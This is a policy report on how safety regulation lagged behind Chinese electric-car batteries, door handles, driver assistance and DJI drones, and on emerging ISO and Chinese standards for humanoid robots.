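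The standard sets separate requirements for systems that keep a car in one lane, systems that can also change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. Testers assess each system on a track and on public roads, and review the maker's documents. The document review helps because no track can reproduce every situation a car will meet. Humanoid robots with learned controllers present the same problem. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the standard also covers data recording, how the car communicates with the driver, and user training. Recorded data could help investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control before a crash.

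By the middle of 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China had combined driver assistance, and over 30% could follow a navigation route. Binding requirements for driver assistance will therefore arrive when most new cars already have it. China has moved earlier on systems that drive without constant supervision. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the country released a mandatory safety standard for them in August 2026. Few private cars could drive that way at the time.

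### Concealed door handles

Concealed handles lie flush with the door and pop out when someone wants to open it. Tesla popularised them with its Model S, and many Chinese makers copied the design because it looks modern and reduces air resistance. About 60% of the 100 best-selling electric and plug-in hybrid models in China had them by early 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

A five-minute fire warning is of little use to people who cannot open the car's doors. A crash can cut the 12-volt power supply, which leaves the outside handle stuck in the door. People inside then have to find a mechanical emergency release, sometimes in the dark or in smoke. The Straits Times' *EV brands including Tesla recall record 4.3 million vehicles in China* (2026) links China's new rules to incidents in which passengers could not escape from burning cars. Relatives of those who died in the SU7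 also asked whether its doors had locked.

MIIT announced a mandatory standard, GB 48001-2026, in February 2026. *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard* (Li, 2026) explains that every door except the tailgate must have a mechanical release inside and outside. According to NetEase, the outside release must still open the door after a crash that sets off devices such as airbags, or after thermal propagation in the battery. It must also leave enough space for a hand.

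All About Industries' *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles* reports that the standard requires turning handles to withstand a force of at least 300 newtons and push-button handles at least 500. The inside handle needs a high-contrast symbol measuring at least 10 by 7 centimetres. Most requirements apply to newly approved models from January 2027, and a further stage follows in January 2028.

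The standard does not apply to cars already on the road, so carmakers had to deal with those through recalls. On 21 August 2026, Tesla and eight other makers announced China's largest recall of electric cars, covering about 4.2 million vehicles. *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall* (Huang, 2026) attributes the recall to interior emergency releases so close in colour to the surrounding trim that people may not find them.

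| Maker | Cars recalled |
|---|---|
| Tesla | Nearly 2,980,000 |
| Xiaomi | 390,500 |
| Leapmotor | 371,200 |
| Xpeng | 264,800 |
| Geely | 92,658 |

The remedies are cheap. Makers will add warning labels, replace the covers of some releases with more visible ones, or update the software so that the windows open after a crash. Labels help passengers who are conscious and can reach the release, but not rescuers outside. Open windows help both, if the car lowers them before it loses power. None of these changes gives old cars the mechanical outside handle that new models will need.

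MIIT's October draft goes further and would ban fully hidden handles. It would also ban foldable displays and the use of swivel seats while driving, and require physical controls for lights and wipers. Makers of already approved models would have to file information on their innovative designs by 1 July 2027. If they do not file and the cars have safety hazards, they would have to stop production and recall the cars.

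### How long the rules took

Regulatory lag depends on when wide use began, which is partly a matter of judgement. The table uses the earliest date the evidence supports for each hazard.

| First binding rule | Start of the period | In force for new models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute fire warning | 2010, when private buyers first got subsidies | January 2021 | About 10 years |
| Driver-assistance standard | 2024 at the latest, when MIIT began drafting | January 2027 | At least 2 years |
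| Mechanical door handles | March 2019, when Tesla built the oldest recalled cars | January 2027 | Nearly 8 years |

Few people bought electric cars in 2010, and counting from 2015 instead shortens the lag for batteries to six years. The ban on battery fires took another five and a half years. The time from the SU7 crash to the driver-assistance standard is 21 months, but that covers only the government's response to one accident and leaves out the years in which people were already using these systems.

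China also tightened its battery rules in stages, first requiring a warning of fire and later requiring makers to prevent the fire. This may have been sensible, because requiring prevention in 2021 could have excluded many batteries then on sale. But in the meantime, makers kept selling cars that could burn after a single cell failed.

The door-handle recall gives a better idea of exposure. If Tesla built the 2.98 million recalled cars at a steady rate between March 2019 and April 2026, they had been in use for an average of almost four years by the time of the recall, or about 11.6 million car-years in total. Production grew, so the true figure is lower, but still in the millions. Few of those years involved a serious crash, but when one happened, a label costing almost nothing might have helped someone get out.

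### Why large makers can favour strict rules

The battery standard should cost large suppliers much less than small ones. CATL, the world's largest maker of car batteries, says it already has the technology to stop heat from spreading between cells. According to *China’s 2026 NEV Safety Standards Require No-Fire Batteries*, one major supplier reported that its full range had passed the new tests by May 2025, more than a year before they became compulsory. Another said its second-generation "blade" battery, a BYD design, exceeded the requirements.

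*China Implements ‘No Fire, No Explosion’ EV Battery Standard* puts the added cost at 15% to 20% of a battery system, or 3,000 to 5,000 yuan per pack. These figures imply a pack cost of roughly 20,000 to 25,000 yuan. Makers of cheap cars face the greatest pressure, because the increase would be 3% to 5% of the price of a 100,000-yuan car but less than 2% of the price of a 300,000-yuan car.

Some published cost estimates deserve caution. ChinaEVHome's *New Battery Standards* (2025) reports increases of more than 20% for weaker suppliers, but the only upgrade it gives a figure for, a ceramic coating inside the cells, adds 1.2% to 2.4% to the cost of a pack. The industry's average increase should also be smaller than 15% to 20% if the largest suppliers had already paid for most of the changes.

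A hypothetical example shows why a supplier might welcome a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose compliance costs 100 million yuan for design and testing, plus 1,000 yuan per battery pack for better materials. A supplier that sells a million packs pays 1,100 yuan per pack, while one that sells 20,000 pays 6,000. If the market price rises by 3,000 yuan, the large supplier earns 1,900 yuan more per pack and the small one earns 3,000 less. The small supplier then has to find more customers, merge or leave the market.

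A supplier that complied early gains even more, because its rivals now have to pay for protection it already provides. In GMT8 Press's *The “Toughest Battery Safety Regulation in History” to Be Implemented*, Yuan Shuai, a co-founder of a Chinese industry salon, expects that some small and mid-sized firms will struggle with the technical and financial demands and may leave the market.

The safety rule also favours LFP batteries, which should be cheaper to bring up to the standard than nickel-rich ones. The government's earlier subsidies for energy density had favoured nickel-rich batteries.

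None of this shows that CATL or BYD caused the government to adopt the standard. A company can benefit from a rule that officials would have written anyway. The door-handle case also fits the explanation badly, because Tesla, which accounts for about 70% of the recall, had the most to fix. Xiaomi and Xpeng had to act too. Support from large makers can make a strict rule easier to pass, but the government was willing to impose one on the market's best-known brands.

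Incumbents can also support rules for reasons that have little to do with safety. They may prefer tests that suit their own designs or paperwork that only a large company can afford. The thermal propagation test is fairly hard to abuse in this way because it specifies a result and lets makers choose how to achieve it. A humanoid standard that prescribed one company's type of joint or sensor would be easier to abuse.

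### How far the rules became international

Countries negotiate common vehicle rules in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum's Global Technical Regulation No. 20 covers electric vehicle safety. The United States, Japan and the European Union proposed the work in November 2011, and China joined them as a co-sponsor, according to UNECE's *Draft global technical regulation on electric vehicle safety* (2017).

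China's most important technical contribution was a thermal propagation test developed with Japan. The tester would set off one cell by heating it, driving a nail through it or overcharging it. The battery would pass if no fire or explosion appeared outside it within five minutes of the warning. In a whole-car test, smoke would also have to stay out of the cabin for those five minutes.

The working group left this test out of the first version of the regulation. It wanted to know whether the ways of setting off a cell gave repeatable results, and whether altering the battery to insert a nail or a heater affected the outcome. Testers also needed a way to tell whether smoke came only from the first cell or meant the fire was spreading. The test was also weak because the maker could choose the method. If that method failed to set off the cell, the battery passed for that method, and the draft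 only advised the maker to check the others.

The group expected to have a robust test by 2018 or 2019, but the second phase of its work lasted until 2026. China required the five-minute warning in its own law from January 2021 and continued to submit papers to the group on how to heat a cell from inside and how to define a hazardous situation.

The amendment from the second phase lets makers either carry out a physical test, for which the text lists five ways of setting off a cell, or document the risks of thermal propagation and what they have done to reduce them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR 20*, a summary of the UN documents, the European Commission expected final adoption in November 2026. The UNECE working party on passive safety approved the amendment in June, and it was on the agenda of the World Forum's session of 16 to 20 November. The amendment's ten sponsors include China,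 the United States and the European Commission.

The March 2026 text of the amendment still requires only a five-minute warning. The global rule is almost six years behind China's on that requirement, and China has since banned the fire itself. BEST Magazine cites industry sources who say that the European Union and the United States agree with China's two-hour threshold and will soon issue similar rules, but the UN text that both sponsored does not support that claim.

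A global technical regulation does not bind countries until they write it into their own law. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, proposed doing so in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; FMVSS No. 305a Electric-powered Vehicles* (2024), more than twelve years after the United States helped to start the work. The EU, Japan and other countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a separate agreement, to which China does not belong. They have added thermal propagation requirements to UN Regulation No. 100, which applies under that agreement, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R100* (2024) records.

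A third phase will take up some subjects that China already regulates, including protection against impacts from below. It will also consider numerical limits for the flammability and toxicity of escaping gas, and the safety of batteries as they age. The European Commission asked for an initial four years, so common rules may not arrive before 2030. China has asked to co-chair the group with Canada and the EU, which would give it more influence over whether its tests become the model.

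Governments have reached agreement sooner on automated driving. In June 2026 the World Forum adopted a global regulation developed by China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) credits China with leading the drafting of the regulation's core content, although this is the Chinese ministry's own account. China's mandatory standard followed less than two months later. Rivalry over cars and technology evidently did not stop these governments from working on a common text, and because they started before automated driving was widely used, they had fewer conflicting national rules to overcome.

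Humanoids may face the same difficulty that delayed the battery test. Laboratories would have to agree on a repeatable way to make a robot fall without altering it, and makers should not be able to choose the push their robot handles best.

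## Drones: safety rules for a product one country dominates

Small drones were in wide use for about a decade before China, the European Union or the United States required makers to build in safety functions. During that time the market leader, DJI of Shenzhen, introduced several of these functions voluntarily but later withdrew one of the most important. American security restrictions now keep most new foreign drones off the US market, however safe they are.

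### Why DJI leads the market

DJI launched its Phantom, a small camera drone that came ready to fly, in January 2013. Aviation rules were mostly for aircraft with trained pilots, and few countries had detailed rules for a device that anyone could buy and fly the same day. Farmers, film crews, surveyors and police forces soon began using drones. According to California Insider, DJI said in December 2025 that more than 1,800 American state and local police and emergency agencies had drone programmes, and that over 80% of them used its technology.

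The Chinese state has supported DJI, but the public evidence does not show how much this contributed to the company's market lead. McNabb (2026), in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*, reports that a US appeals court upheld a finding that DJI received certain assistance from the Chinese government. That finding does little to show whether DJI would have led the market without the assistance.

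The evidence for DJI's commercial advantage is stronger. American operators told ABC News that they chose Chinese drones for their low cost and high performance. Police officers and dealers quoted in KrASIA's *DJI to the rescue?* said that American drones cost three to four times as much and were less advanced. Subsidies and DJI's much larger production may each explain part of the price gap. These customers had no Chinese deployment target to meet, unlike the state companies that have to find work for humanoids.

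DJI can also spread the cost of developing a safety feature over many more drones than its rivals can. Its record fits fairly well with the prediction that a dominant maker would add such features before the law required them.

### Who introduced each safety function

**Geofencing** compares a drone's GPS position with a map of restricted areas. DJI introduced it around airports in 2013, when no rule required it, and added more zones in 2015 and 2016, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. With the 2015 version, the drone warned the pilot and would not enter a restricted area (Fortune, 2015). DJI was also working with the start-up Airmap to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events. A drone had just crashed into the stands at the US Open tennis tournament. DJI's American rival 3D Robotics also had geofencing, so at least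 two makers acted before regulators did.

**Remote identification** makes a drone transmit its identity and position during flight. DJI launched a system for this in 2017, but authorities needed a special DJI receiver to use it. ASTM International, a standards organisation based in the United States, published a common specification, F3411, in early 2020. It uses Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, so people without DJI's equipment can pick up the signal on an ordinary phone with the right app. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its rule in January 2021, after both DJI and ASTM had acted.

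Altitude limits stop a drone from climbing above a set height. DJI (2025) says it was the first to install them, but gives no date. Since 2016, US rules have required commercial pilots to stay below 400 feet (122 metres) in most cases, but have not required drones to have a built-in limit. The EU requires its lightest class of drone to have a built-in limit of 120 metres. This is measured from the take-off point rather than the ground below, so a drone launched from a hill 100 metres above a valley can fly 220 metres above the valley floor.

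**Detection of crewed aircraft** helps a drone pilot avoid helicopters and planes. DJI says it was the first to fit sensors that detect approaching aircraft. Its system receives the position signals that many aircraft broadcast and warns the pilot, who then has to move the drone out of the way. It cannot detect aircraft that do not broadcast. The testing laboratory 中认联科 (2024) says China's mandatory standard has requirements on "perception and avoidance", but these may concern obstacles more than aircraft. EU class marks and the US remote identification rule do not require aircraft detection.

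DJI has an obvious interest in presenting itself as the pioneer, and it published its list of firsts in an announcement that it was removing a safety feature.

### The removal of DJI's geofence

DJI replaced its no-fly zones with warnings in Britain and several EU countries from January 2024, and in the United States from 13 January 2025. American pilots who install the update see FAA data and an alert near restricted airspace, but the software no longer stops the drone from entering. DJI argues that the pilot is legally responsible for the flight, that official maps have improved, and that remote identification makes it easier to catch offenders.

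Some people suspected another motive, retaliation against the US government. Moore points out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the American announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI drones. DJI denied any connection. The European change a year earlier supports DJI's denial, since a change in Europe would be an odd way to retaliate against Washington.

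A collision near Los Angeles made the change look worse than the evidence justifies. On 8 January 2025, a DJI drone weighing less than 250 grams damaged a firefighting aircraft and put it temporarily out of service. Engadget cites the accident as an example of what can go wrong without geofencing, but it happened five days before the American update. Moore adds that the collision seems to have occurred outside the temporary flight restrictions then in force, so a geofence might not have stopped the drone anyway.

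The update still removed some protection. Pilots can switch off remote identification on DJI's lightest models, which now have no geofence either. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose careless pilots would make 1,000 flights into airport airspace each month, 800 of them with DJI drones. If a geofence stops 90% of the DJI flights, 280 flights remain in total. If a warning stops only half of the DJI flights, 600 remain. Measuring the real effect would require comparing airspace violations before and after the update.

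DJI's voluntary geofence worked for more than a decade, longer than it takes to pass many laws. Because DJI controlled the software, the geofence protected against careless flying across a large share of the world's drones. But DJI could withdraw it in any country without a regulator's approval. A voluntary measure is most reliable while it serves the firm's interests, and once governments had published their own rules and maps, DJI had less reason to annoy customers by blocking their flights.

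### The binding rules and how late they came

China's first mandatory drone standard, GB 42590-2023, took effect on 1 June 2024. Xinhua's *China publishes first mandatory national standard for civil drone industry* (2023) reports that it covers 17 areas, including electronic fences, remote identification, emergency procedures, structural strength, falls and the data link between the drone and its pilot. It applies to micro, light and small drones but not to model aircraft. The standard works alongside flight regulations that took effect five months earlier and cover everything from design to operation (Zhao, *China issues rules to manage use of drones*, 2023).

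Two further mandatory standards took effect on 1 May 2026. Under one, a drone must not work until its owner has registered and activated it. Under the other, it must report its identity, position, speed and status to the authorities from the moment it is switched on, according to China Daily. SESEC, a European standards office in China, says that drones already in use have 36 months to comply with the identification standard, which gives their owners until May 2029.

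The EU sorts drones into classes, and each drone's class mark shows buyers where it may fly. Since January 2024, makers have had to put these marks on new drones for ordinary low-risk use. A drone in class C1, which may fly fairly close to people, must either weigh less than 900 grams or transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head if it falls at full speed. The maker of a heavier drone can therefore meet the rule by using softer or breakable parts instead of reducing the drone's weight. A humanoid standard could offer a similar choice, because the harm from a falling robot also depends on more than its mass.

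The United States has no equivalent of the class mark. The FAA mostly regulates pilots and flights, and its main equipment rule for small drones is remote identification. Makers had to comply from September 2022 and pilots from September 2023, although the FAA delayed enforcement against pilots until 16 March 2024 (DRONELIFE, 2024).

| First binding technical requirement for makers | In force | Time since January 2013 |
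|---|---|---|
| US remote identification | September 2022 | Almost 10 years |
| EU class marks | January 2024 | 11 years |
| China's GB 42590-2023 | June 2024 | Almost 11½ years |

January 2013 is an early starting point, and counting from 2015 would shorten each lag by two years. Rules for pilots also came sooner than rules for the drones themselves. The US issued its pilot rules in 2016, less than four years after the Phantom's release.

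China was the slowest of the three to set technical requirements, but its industrial policy is unlikely to be the main reason. Although the delay is consistent with a government hesitating to burden a successful industry, the EU and the United States had no company like DJI to protect and were less than two years faster. All three governments let consumer drones spread while they worked out how to fit them into airspace designed for much larger aircraft.

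A short lag also achieves little if nobody uses the rule. *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares remote identification to a digital license plate. Three years after the FAA issued its rule, organisations representing local police told the GAO that they had received no information from the FAA about how to use it.

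### Where the requirements match

The rules agree most closely on the height of ordinary flights and on how a drone identifies itself to people nearby.

| Function | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofencing | Electronic fence required | Warning required for most classes | Not required |
| Remote identification | Continuous reports to the authorities | Local broadcast for most classes | Local broadcast |
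| Usual height limit | 120 metres | 120 metres | 400 feet (122 metres) |
| Detection of crewed aircraft | Possibly part of "perception and avoidance" | Not required | Not required |

EU and US requirements for drone broadcasts are similar largely because of ASTM's F3411 standard. The FAA specifies what information a drone must send but leaves the technical details to a method it accepts, and in August 2022 it accepted one based on F3411. The European standard EN 4709-002 uses largely the same message format, so a maker can meet both sets of rules with the same radio and nearly the same software.

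Unlike the other two, China's 2026 standard requires a connection through which the authorities can follow each flight. FAA officials said they had no current plans to add such a network to the US system and mentioned practical limits such as signal interference, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*. A system that lets officials watch every flight as it happens is also politically easier to introduce in China than in the United States. Continuous reporting may help prevent collisions, but a country could reasonably reject it on privacy grounds without caring less about safety.

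ISO has had less influence on these rules. It published a standard for safe drone operation in 2019, but its standard for remote identification came out in 2023, after the FAA had accepted ASTM's approach and shortly before China published GB 42590. When an international standard comes after national rules, its backers have to persuade regulators to change them, and the same could happen with humanoids.

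### From a security review to a ban on new models

American agencies began restricting Chinese drones before most of these technical rules existed. The Interior Department stopped non-emergency drone flights in October 2019. Congress later barred federal agencies from buying certain foreign drones, with exceptions for uses such as fighting wildfires. Several states have their own bans. Florida set aside $25 million to help police and other agencies replace their drones but did not let them keep using the old ones until they wore out, according to *Compromised Air Space*.

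In December 2024 Congress gave the government a year to review the risks of two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel. DJI asked five agencies for a review three times during 2025, but none began one, according to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026). On 21 December a group of agencies instead issued a general finding that foreign drones were a security risk. The next day the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-made drones and critical parts to its "Covered List". The FCC has to approve a drone's radio equipment before anyone can sell the drone, and new models on the list generally cannot get that approval.

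The FCC has since made some exceptions and proposed going further. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list* that the agency exempted toy drones in June 2026, after the Pentagon judged them low-risk. Drones that the Pentagon has cleared, or that have at least 65% American components by value, are exempt until January 2028. Other foreign makers can get conditional approval after promising to move production to the United States.

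On 21 July 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed to stop sales of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved. Its definition includes any drone that weighs 55 pounds or more, or that has thermal imaging or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with a laser). People would be able to keep using drones they already owned, and the federal government could still buy the affected models. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October.

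DJI is contesting the restrictions in court. On 14 August an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the Pentagon's finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, because the public version of the Pentagon's explanation was completely blacked out. DJI stays on the Pentagon's list in the meantime, and the ruling does not affect the FCC's ban.

### The security case

The government is concerned about how foreign drones could be misused, whether or not DJI has already misused its own. The FCC cites a finding that foreign drones could carry out surveillance, send data abroad or be used in attacks, and that someone could disable them through a software update. According to California Insider, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency also warned in a 2024 alert that an update could add spying functions without the user's knowledge, and that a drone connected to a network could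 collect information from it. Dependence on China is another risk, because American police and fire services would have few substitutes if it stopped exporting drones or parts.

DJI's geofencing update illustrates the concern about software by showing how much control a maker keeps after a sale. That single update changed where the company's drones would fly across the United States, although DJI announced it openly and it required pilots' acceptance.

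Some evidence also suggests that the risk is smaller than the ban implies. In 2021 the Interior Department found that its security measures sufficiently reduced the potential risks, partly because it flies drones mostly over land open to the public and far from sensitive sites. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the American security firm OnDefend tested several DJI models and found no back doors, no data leaving the country and no workable way to hijack the drones, according to Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Curb on Chinese Drones Hurts American Users* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and argues against the ban. The tests also covered only the software the testers had, which the next update could change.

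The classified evidence may be stronger than the public evidence, but a manufacturer cannot design a drone to meet a requirement it is not allowed to read.

### Less reason to agree on standards

Before the ban, a foreign maker that met the FAA's rules could sell in the United States, so following the ASTM specification gave it access to a large market. Now such a maker can meet every safety rule and still fail to get FCC approval for a new model. The exemptions depend mainly on where a company makes its drones and whether the Pentagon trusts the company. A foreign maker trying to return to the American market therefore gains more from moving a factory than from improving a safety function.

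The ban also discourages improvements to drones already on sale. The law firm Wiley explains in *In Unexpected First of Its Kind Action* that existing foreign models cannot get approval for changes that need an amended FCC authorisation. A maker can still sell the old version, but it probably cannot add a better system for identifying the drone or detecting aircraft if that system needs a new radio.

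The "military-grade" proposal would conflict with safety more directly. Popa (2026) reports in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* that it would remove DJI models including the Air 3S, Avata 360 and Mini 5 Pro from sale. These drones use LiDAR to avoid obstacles, according to Space War's *The FCC's August 2026 notice would retroactively pull sales clearance* (2026). The FCC is right that LiDAR can also map terrain and help a drone navigate without GPS, but banning every drone that has it would treat a short-range sensor for avoiding trees the same as a survey instrument. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* adds that even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, did not fully endorse the proposal. Respondents to such consultations are usually those with the most to lose, so the 98.6% figure does not measure public opinion.

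Some incentive to agree on standards remains. DJI and American makers that export to Europe still need EU class marks to sell there, and the shared broadcast format is still in use. But Chinese and American makers no longer have the US market as a common reason to agree, which is more likely to harm future standards, such as one for detecting crewed aircraft, than existing ones. Restrictions on Chinese robots could have a similar effect on humanoid standards, which are at a much earlier stage.

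### What happened to safety

The Interior Department provides the clearest evidence because it used drones for dangerous work and kept records. GAO's *Federal Lands* (2024) examined the four bureaus that flew drones most. These bureaus bought 692 drones in fiscal years 2017 to 2019 but only 23 in 2021 to 2023. The average price the department paid rose from about $2,600 to more than $15,000.

| Bureau | Flights in fiscal 2019 | Flights in fiscal 2023 |
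|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management | 3,643 | 528 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 1,340 | 689 |
| National Park Service | 588 | 789 |
| US Geological Survey | 3,170 | 1,649 |
| Total | 8,741 | 3,655 |

Flights fell by 58% overall, although the department had allowed non-emergency flights again in October 2022. The GAO warns that other factors may also have affected the number of flights. Severe fire years, for example, increased the Park Service's flights.

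Emergency flights were exempt from the ban, but the bureaus still ran short of drones for them as old ones wore out. Land managers sometimes start small, planned fires to remove vegetation that would feed a larger one. A drone can do this with nobody on board, while a helicopter needs three people flying close to the ground, possibly in smoke. Officials told the GAO that they had gone back to helicopters for some of this work. A leaked department memo from 2020 had warned that refusing to buy drones for it "directly transfers risk to firefighters" (DroneXL, 2020). The department replied at the time that its order also protected people and addressed serious security concerns. Neither the memo nor the GAO gives injury figures, so the evidence suggests that crews faced more danger but doesn't show whether more of them were hurt.

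Some of the approved replacement drones that the department tested crashed suddenly because of propeller faults. By early 2024 officials had found more reliable ones. In November 2024 a federal laboratory had eight experienced emergency-service pilots test five approved drones in Miami. Only one, Skydio's X10D, met all their expectations, according to UAS Vision's *NUSTL Publishes Assessment Report on Blue UAS for First Responders*.

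A later test in Manhattan seems to have gone worse. Science and Technology Daily, relying on the trade site DroneXL, reports that tall buildings interfered with radio signals and three drones could not fly reliably, while two DJI drones worked normally. The newspaper also accuses the US government of hiding DJI's results. If the report is accurate, a police force that switched to one of the three unreliable drones could lose contact with it above a crowded street.

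The ban may eventually improve the alternatives. The FCC says more than $4 billion has gone to American drone companies and related producers since December 2025. But until the alternatives get cheaper, many agencies will probably keep their old drones longer. By fiscal 2024, nearly all the drones in the four Interior bureaus were at least five years old, and the department expects a drone to last three to five years.

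## How ISO and China are writing standards for humanoids

ISO published its drone identification standard after regulators had chosen other methods, but it has started earlier on humanoids. Its first safety standard for robots that balance actively could appear in mid-2028. China has already approved six national standards for humanoids, which mostly measure what a robot can do, and in December 2026 MIIT proposed nine mandatory ones.

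### From proposal to ISO standard

The countries on an ISO technical committee vote on whether to begin a new standard. If they agree, a working group of experts writes a draft and the committee reviews it. ISO's national members then vote on the draft twice, and at least 75% of those voting must approve it each time (ISO, 2026).

| Stage | What happens | ISO 25785-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on starting the project | Approved by mid-2025 |
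| Working draft | Experts write and comment on the text | Comments closed on 21 June 2025 |
| Committee draft | The technical committee reviews the text | Consultation open in June 2026 |
| Draft International Standard | National members hold the first vote | Still to come |
| Final draft | National members hold the second vote | Still to come |
| Publication | ISO issues the standard | July 2028, if the timetable holds |

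Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. Novanta supplies robot components and takes part in the work. ISO lists the project at stage 30.20, the start of the committee-draft consultation, and apparently had not announced a later stage by early December 2026. The project could take longer than planned, since the new edition of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years.

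Each country has one vote at ISO. If 24 countries vote on a draft, seven objections are enough to block it. China makes about 90% of the world's humanoids, according to MERICS, but it still has only one vote, so it has to gain influence by contributing to the text and persuading other countries.

The draft covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that need active control to stay balanced. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not have covered the amusement park in Xinjiang where a robot kicked a child. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled entirely by an operator. A humanoid that someone steers by remote control would be outside the standard, even in a factory.

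Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate part 2 on integrating robots into a workplace, which would be the natural place for rules on blind corners and minimum distances. Without it, a factory could buy a robot that meets part 1 and still install it dangerously.

Europe is working on the same text. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, from Germany's national standards body, DIN, records a parallel European project, prEN ISO 25785-1, which began on 9 January 2026. With a shared text, makers would not have to design for different requirements in Europe and elsewhere. The text could also later become a harmonised standard under EU law.

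ISO is also drafting ISO 25874, a standard for safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. It could help with humanoids that move between factories and public places, but it is only a working draft and does not cover industrial robots that fall under ISO 10218.

### The experts in Working Group 12

Working Group 12 of ISO/TC 299 is writing ISO 25785-1. According to Novanta, manufacturers, safety engineers and other technical experts meet for several days at a time to debate the wording, and smaller groups revise it between meetings. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* describes a meeting of 40 to 50 international experts in Barcelona. Agility Robotics is one of the companies involved.

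China's national standards body belongs to ISO and can nominate experts, but little public evidence shows what Chinese experts do in this group. Neither Novanta nor Werner says how many Chinese experts participate or what they propose.

One difficulty for the group is deciding how much to prescribe. Novanta says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. For example, a standard could require that a robot losing power not injure anyone within a certain distance, and let the maker choose among brakes, a controlled sitting motion and a larger exclusion zone. This would make it harder for one company to turn its design into a requirement. But laboratories would still need a common test, including how to push the robot and when to cut its power.

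Taking part also has commercial benefits. Novanta says participants learn early what markets and regulators will expect. A company that knows in 2026 that a stopping function is likely to become necessary can design it into its next robot, while a competitor that first reads the standard in 2028 may have to redesign a finished product.

### What the IEEE study group recommended

Before the ISO text reached the committee stage, the IEEE study group led by Aaron Prather examined which standards humanoids would need. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that more than 60 people took part and spent over a year interviewing makers and users. The group's final findings, published in September 2025, are recommendations to standards bodies, so a maker cannot claim to comply with them.

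The group recommended work in three areas:

- **Classification:** a common way to describe a robot's body, behaviour and uses, so that makers know which standards apply.
- **Stability:** measures and tests of balance, and rules for how a robot should respond when it is about to fall.
- **Human-robot interaction:** guidance on working together safely, making a robot's behaviour understandable and training its users.

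The draft ISO 25785-1 addresses stability, but only for industrial use. Prather also says in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook robots' emotional influence and their contact with untrained users. The draft omits most of this because it excludes homes and public places.

Prather expected the resulting standards to take another 18 to 36 months, so they would arrive between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman concluded that makers could not deploy humanoids in volume before 2027, because the robots could not safely work around people without the standards. He thought the wait would probably reduce the pressure to rush robots to market.

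Makers have not waited for ISO 25785-1. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and in September Agility introduced a robot designed to work without barriers, almost two years before the standard is due. Oitzman may still be right about factories, where most humanoids are in small trials. But organisers of public shows let spectators stand next to moving robots even though there was no standard.

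### China's committee for humanoid standards

MIIT set up its own technical committee for humanoids and embodied AI, TC08, on 26 December 2025. Its chairman is Xie Shaofeng, the ministry's chief engineer, and its vice-chairmen include Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of Agibot, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. The committee writes sector standards, which apply to one industry and under Chinese law are always recommended, not mandatory.

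TC08 began with six working groups, covering general matters, limbs and components, AI and computing, complete robots, applications, and safety. Ma (2026) reports in *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production* that it added a seventh, for data, in July 2026.

The ministry originally put capability ahead of safety. Its founding plan for the committee, *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, called for the first standards to cover perception and decision-making, physical tasks, interfaces between parts, and simulation and testing. Safety and ethics were topics for preliminary research, along with uses in industry and homes. This order suited makers that needed compatible parts and a way to compare robots, but work on preventing injuries started later.

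On 28 February 2026 the committee published a "standards system", which organises the subjects that future standards should cover. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users took part, according to SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. One of the system's six areas is safety and ethics. TC08 also named 52 standards to develop urgently, on subjects including safety protocols and data.

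A listed standard may be years from use or may never be published. SESEC gives the status of 14 Chinese projects on embodied AI: five at the drafting stage, three open for comment, two awaiting approval, two in preliminary research, one under development and one cancelled. None was in force. The cancelled project was a scale for grading robots' intelligence. A guidance document with almost the same title had reached the approval stage by October, so the work apparently continued in another form.

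MIIT's August draft guideline sets targets of at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies promoting and applying them, according to Xinhua. More than 100 humanoid standards were already in development or preliminary research in China and abroad, so China could meet much of the standards target by finishing existing projects.

Some of the planned standards are for particular jobs. In June MIIT proposed sector standards for humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories. Wheeled and tracked robots cannot reach about 30% of inspection points in substations, and Xinhua reports that the lack of a standard is holding back the use of humanoids there. The substation standard would set technical requirements and rules for managing the robots. It could also cover hazards related to severe conditions, such as strong magnetic fields, that the ISO draft excludes. The appliance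 standard is mainly a way to measure how well a robot does its job.

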